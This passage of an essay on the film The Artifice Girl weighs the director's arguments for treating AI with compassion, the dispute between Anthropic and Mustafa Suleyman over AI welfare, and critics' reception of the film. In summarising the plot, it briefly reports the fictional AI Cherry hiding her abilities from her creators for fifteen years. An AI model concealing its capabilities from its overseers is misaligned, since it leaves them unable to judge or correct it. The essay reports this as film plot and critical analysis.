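The principle is sound but doesn't settle much. Under it, investigators should look for anyone their method might hurt, and the charity behind Sweetie gave up undercover work on similar grounds. But it doesn't establish how much harm to a decoy would be too much when the alternative is harm to children. Speaking with Gingold, Ritch left this open, asking how much of ourselves we are willing to compromise in order to succeed. Even that question is about the effect on the investigators, not the harm to Cherry that she complains about.

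### Practising compassion

Ritch's most frequent advice is to start treating AI with compassion now. He told /Film that "we might not be able to know when we've crossed the line", and told Dower that we will notice only long after we have crossed it. He conflates two arguments here that need different support.

One of Ritch's arguments for treating AI kindly is that it builds good habits. He told Meyers that he loved someone's suggestion that people should say please and thank you to Siri and Alexa as practice for the day when such systems have feelings, and not necessarily for the device's benefit. When he spoke to Gingold in 2022, he also recommended compassion towards any intelligence, artificial or not, "so we can develop the right habits". This argument works even if the machine feels nothing. Kant similarly argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

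The argument depends on people's manners towards a smart speaker carrying over to someone who matters, and Ritch offers no evidence that they do. Practising tenderness on a product might also make a person easier for the company selling it to manipulate. And good manners may not prevent the real wrong, since Gareth could have said please every time he sent Cherry into a chat room.

The other argument is about caution. Ritch told /Film that an AI might copy human behaviour so accurately that nobody could tell the difference. If we can't rule out that it has feelings, we have a reason not to treat it in ways that would be terrible if it did. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the feelings are and how much we would lose by taking the precaution. A small chance is enough to justify a precaution that loses us little, but withdrawing a decoy that protects children would require a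 much higher chance.

Caution also takes more than compassion, because people readily see feelings in things that have none and deny feelings to creatures that have them. Cherry's face encourages the first mistake, though people might make the second if the same program had no face.

Neither argument requires any present AI to be conscious, and in these interviews Ritch never says that one is conscious or a person. The closest he comes is the borrowed remark about Siri and Alexa, which is about the future. He raises the question of rights but does not answer it. He told Starburst that it is "a very short road" from arguing about whether filmmakers may bring back a dead actor with deepfakes to asking whether robots should have rights.

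### The dispute over AI welfare

AI companies have since begun to argue about such questions, though Ritch has not been involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave and treats its moral status as an open question. Anthropic relies on the argument from caution: it does not claim that Claude feels anything, but letting a model leave an abusive conversation has little downside.

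Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued the opposite side in an essay in August 2025. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but expected developers to be able to build AI that seems conscious soon. He worried that people would believe the illusion and campaign for machine rights at the expense of people and animals who can suffer. He thought research on AI welfare was premature and even dangerous, and wanted companies to stop making their products appear to have an inner life.

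We don't yet have the facts to decide between Suleyman and Anthropic. In May 2026, Shevlin and Williams gave odds that frontier systems are conscious. Those odds are high enough that Suleyman shouldn't dismiss the question, but not high enough to show that Anthropic's models have any welfare to protect.

Suleyman's objection is a serious problem for Ritch's argument about habits. If the danger is that people will believe AI has feelings it doesn't have, encouraging them to practise on Siri makes that more likely. The objection is less of a problem for the argument from caution, because a company can avoid making its products look conscious and still investigate whether they are. But Suleyman's remedy would rule out Cherry, because anyone who builds a decoy like her has to make it seem conscious.

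## How critics judged the film's ideas

Most critics liked *The Artifice Girl*. On 30 November 2026, Rotten Tomatoes rated 92 per cent of its 49 reviews as favourable. Audiences at the Fantasia International Film Festival, where it premiered, voted it best international feature, according to the festival's *26th Edition of Fantasia Announces Audience Awards* (2022). Trieste Science+Fiction Festival (2022) gave it the Asteroide Award, for directors on their first, second or third film. It won the Jury's Choice and the audience award at Bucheon in South Korea, according to Asian Film Festivals' *27th Bucheon International Fantastic Film Festival* (2023). NPR's critics listed it among the best films and television of 2023.

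Scores and prizes like these show how much people liked a film, not whether its argument is sound. The 92 per cent is also weaker praise than it looks. It stands for 45 favourable reviews and 4 unfavourable ones, and Apple TV's page gives the average rating as 7.2. Viewers on Rotten Tomatoes were less favourable, at 74 per cent from more than 250 ratings. In a list of the best AI films, MovieMaker ranked it ninth, ahead of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, and cited Rotten Tomatoes in support. But the Rotten Tomatoes score is the share of reviews that are favourable, so a film that nearly everyone finds fairly good can outscore one that half its audience loves.

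### Does the film argue, or only ask?

Phuong Le gave the film two stars in the Guardian and wrote that it fails to turn its ideas into "a cogent argument". Jon Mendelsohn had made a similar complaint on the entertainment site CBR the day after the premiere, in a review whose headline includes the phrase "awkwardly explores interesting ideas".

In Film Daze's *Fantasia 2022 ‘The Artifice Girl’ Review*, the critic thought that the questions about using Cherry, and about whether her emotions are real, stagnate after the opening and "run in the same circles". The critic also found some of the film's conclusions questionable and too defensive of AI. The film can reach conclusions even though its debate goes in circles because they come roughly from the plot instead of from anyone's reasoning. Amos wins the dispute about Cherry in act two because she confesses, not because he finds a reason that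 Gareth can't answer.

Film Daze's critic gives the example of Deena comparing Cherry to children, who also once had no rights, and calls the comparison weak. The criticism is partly fair. People in authority have withheld rights from those who deserved them, but that history doesn't show that Cherry deserves rights too, because the people who denied children rights generally knew that children could suffer.

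Noel Murray of the Los Angeles Times, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, had a higher opinion of the debate. He found "a series of invigorating arguments" about creating and then exploiting an intelligent program. Murray and Le could both be right, since characters can argue well even if the script never brings their arguments together.

In the film, Gareth says, "No feeling, no need for consent", and Amos warns that this is a slippery slope. Father Son Holy Gore's *[Fantasia 2022] THE ARTIFICE GIRL* (2022), an early essay, supports Amos with counterexamples, including a coma patient, a drunk person, someone with no feeling below the waist and a dead body. These refute the line as Gareth puts it, because nobody thinks that unconsciousness makes consent unnecessary. But everyone on the list has felt things and had wishes. Gareth could make a narrower claim, that consent doesn't matter for something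 that has never felt anything and never will, and none of the counterexamples would refute it. The dispute would then be about whether Cherry feels, and Film Daze complained that it always ends up there.

The essay's comparison with animals is stronger. It argues that people who eat meat too often excuse themselves by denying that animals have emotions. Gareth has a similar motive for wanting to believe that Cherry feels nothing, and Amos asks him whether he avoids consulting her because he is afraid she will refuse. This motive is a good reason not to let Gareth decide whether she has feelings, though it doesn't prove that she does.

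Ritch has said he wanted to start a conversation, which answers anyone who finds the film preachy. It doesn't answer Le, because a film can leave its conclusion open and still owe the audience good arguments on each side. Ritch also had a message in mind, since he described the film to Gingold as "a cautionary tale about how we as humans treat that technology". The Trieste jury saw "a beneficial use of technology" in the film, while Jongsuk Thomas Nam took it as "a friendly warning" in a programme note for Bucheon, which Asian Film Festivals reprints. Ritch might count these different readings as success, though Le could cite them as evidence that the argument isn't clear.

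### Talk in closed rooms

Jacob Oller made the fullest case against the film in *AI Sci-Fi The Artifice Girl’s Compelling Premise Hides Buggy Source Code*, a festival review for Paste that gave it 5.9. His complaint is nearly the reverse of Le's. He thought the characters voice every point viewers might have raised with each other afterwards, so the film "can feel less like drama and more like PowerPoint". In *Blade Runner*, by contrast, viewers watch an artificial human struggle through a test designed to expose it, and need no voiceover to explain the idea.

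Puhr liked the film much more but also thought that Ritch overexplains. He would have cut Gareth's long speech about why he gave Cherry her face and let a single photograph imply the reason. But Cherry already has the photograph and wants Gareth to explain it. After fifty years of lies he owes her an explanation, so the speech is justified, though it should be a little shorter.

Other critics defended the film's heavy use of dialogue. Adam Kempenaar of the podcast Filmspotting, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, expected people to call the film "too talky". He answered that the lighting, blocking and editing are plainly deliberate and that the confined spaces create intimacy and urgency. MovieMaker's festival review said Ritch does countless things screenwriters are told not to do, such as having characters "hypothesize about big concepts", but found the film almost impossible to stop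 watching, largely because of the actors. Signal Horizon's *SXSW 2023 The Artifice Girl Review* compared the film to a well-acted play, as a warning to viewers and not a criticism.

These replies show that the talk needn't be dull. But Oller objects that it does the audience's thinking for them, and good acting doesn't fix that. He wrote that viewers leave with nothing but ringing ears, but in November 2026 a Rotten Tomatoes user reported "still pondering it months later".

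Ritch told Dower that he kept the action in the room because he wanted to follow the conversations that developers have behind closed doors. He explained to Rue Morgue that the team ruled out flashbacks and montages early on so that the audience would feel like "a fly on the wall". He told Gingold that he paired each new secret with a new mystery to stop the exposition piling up. Robert Kojder (2023), writing for Flickering Myth, judged that the film works mostly as a "stagey moral drama" and misses opportunities nearly everywhere else. But he accepted that filming the stings, however riveting, would have meant coaching a child to act them out.

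That is a good enough reason to keep the stings off screen, but leaving them out weakens the case against Gareth. Viewers never see what the work does to Cherry. Their only evidence that it makes her miserable is her own statement in act three, and she once hid her abilities for fifteen years. Ritch could have shown her just after a session without showing the session itself.

Critics mostly agreed that the opening interrogation is excellent, and Oller and Film Daze praised it. They disagreed much more about the last act. Oller called it "terrible" and found its monologues too obvious. MovieMaker missed the earlier pace but thought the slowdown essential. Kojder, who found the middle act the weakest, was moved by the final scenes. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, but viewers who still doubt that Cherry has feelings are also likely to find her outburst overwrought.

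### Is Cherry's status left open?

Take One thought Ritch let viewers decide for themselves how to see Cherry. Its review compares the film to a "Rorschach test", in which some people never forget that she is artificial and others, like Amos, wonder whether she longs to follow her own desires.

In Review Online took a different view. Its critic asked when emotions become real if a program can move people by imitating them. The critic wrote that Ritch "seems to have his mind made up", though some viewers may not be convinced. Other responses suggest that he convinced most of his audience. The Bucheon jury, quoted by Asian Film Festivals, wrote that Cherry "evolves to become more sentient", treating this as simply part of the plot. Ayrton-Lewis Avery (2024), reviewing the film for Battle Royale With Cheese, said that by the end "we start to think of her as a human". If the film really worked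 like an inkblot, more critics should have agreed with Gareth.

Ritch told Kermode that he left Matthews's picture almost unaltered because he wanted viewers to see Cherry as Amos does. He also said that the more Gareth insists she has no emotions, "the more the audience wants to prove him wrong". These are legitimate ways to tell a story, but they push viewers towards Amos's view.

Cherry's blinking shows how much depends on the actor. Puhr noticed that Cherry blinks more in the early scenes, as though she needed extra time to compute a reply, and he admired how such flaws later disappear. According to Dower's interview, Ritch wondered on set whether Cherry should blink at all, and Matthews, the child actor who plays her, told him she had already looked into how often an AI blinks. The blinking that Puhr read as a sign of what was going on inside Cherry therefore came from Matthews's research.

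The best evidence that Ritch saw the difficulty is the half-built robot that sits in the corner of the room after the first time jump. Father Son Holy Gore asks whether people would still see Cherry as human if she thought and spoke from inside it. The film never tests this, because the body she eventually gets has Matthews's face. If Cherry had spoken from the scrappy robot, or only in text, viewers would have had to work out what they believed about her without a human face to help them. Take One's description fits the first act well but hardly fits the last.

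### Stories of hostile machines

Several critics welcomed a film about AI in which the AI doesn't attack anyone. In Variety, Dennis Harvey praised it as intelligent science fiction without action, and /Film preferred its approach to that of the action-packed *I, Robot*. Johnston contrasted it with recent stories such as *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and was glad to find one "where the flaw is in the human".

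Puhr compared the film with *Ex Machina*, where he saw lust and greed behind the creators, whereas Gareth's team are so sure of their good cause that they don't notice what they are doing. Viewers can easily dismiss a greedy inventor as a different sort of person, but Ritch's characters are harder to dismiss because most people believe their own intentions are good.

Sympathetic machines are an old subject, however, so /Film's headline goes too far in calling this the only film asking the right questions about AI at the time. The film reminded Ty Burr, another critic quoted by Rotten Tomatoes, of Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001). Ritch himself told Rue Morgue that someone introduced him to *Star Trek: The Next Generation* while he was shooting the first act, and that he realised people had been "doing this so well for so many years".

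A kind fictional machine is also no better evidence about real AI than a murderous one, because a writer decided how each would turn out. The film may correct a habit of expecting the worst from machines, as Johnston hoped, but it gives no reason to think real ones will turn out well.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the film's premiere and five before its general release, so public discussion of AI was quite different when early and later critics reviewed it. Cinapse's *Fantasia 2022* opens with that summer's claims that a Google system was gaining sentience and with image generators that could depict Godzilla in a pumpkin patch. Father Son Holy Gore thought the film timely for reasons unrelated to computers, connecting Cherry's lack of say over herself with the MeToo movement and the US Supreme Court's then-recent decision to overturn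 *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights.

By spring 2023, reviewers often brought up chatbots. Johnston mentioned students using ChatGPT for homework, and In Review Online mentioned the many opinion pieces for and against the technology. Kojder noted the film's "timely theatrical release", and Rue Morgue's introduction to its interview with Ritch called the release "threateningly topical".

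The new attention also brought arguments over artists' jobs, which Ritch told /Film he hadn't foreseen. He said the film "isn't really about those ideas", and that a more realistic treatment of AI would now have to address them.

There is little sign that ChatGPT made critics like the film more. The Fantasia audience gave it their prize before ChatGPT was released, and Oller and Film Daze made their objections in the same period. Le's two-star review appeared in April 2023, when AI was a very fashionable subject. The timing seems to have affected how critics interpreted the film more than how highly they rated it.

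Critics were still reviewing the film in 2024. In reviews from that year quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, Joshua Polanski of Offscreen marvelled at Ritch's script and performance, and Katelyn Nelson of Daily Grindhouse found the film "both unique and necessary" as technology shifts from a luxury to a necessity. Both are film reviews rather than scholarly work on the film's argument about consent.
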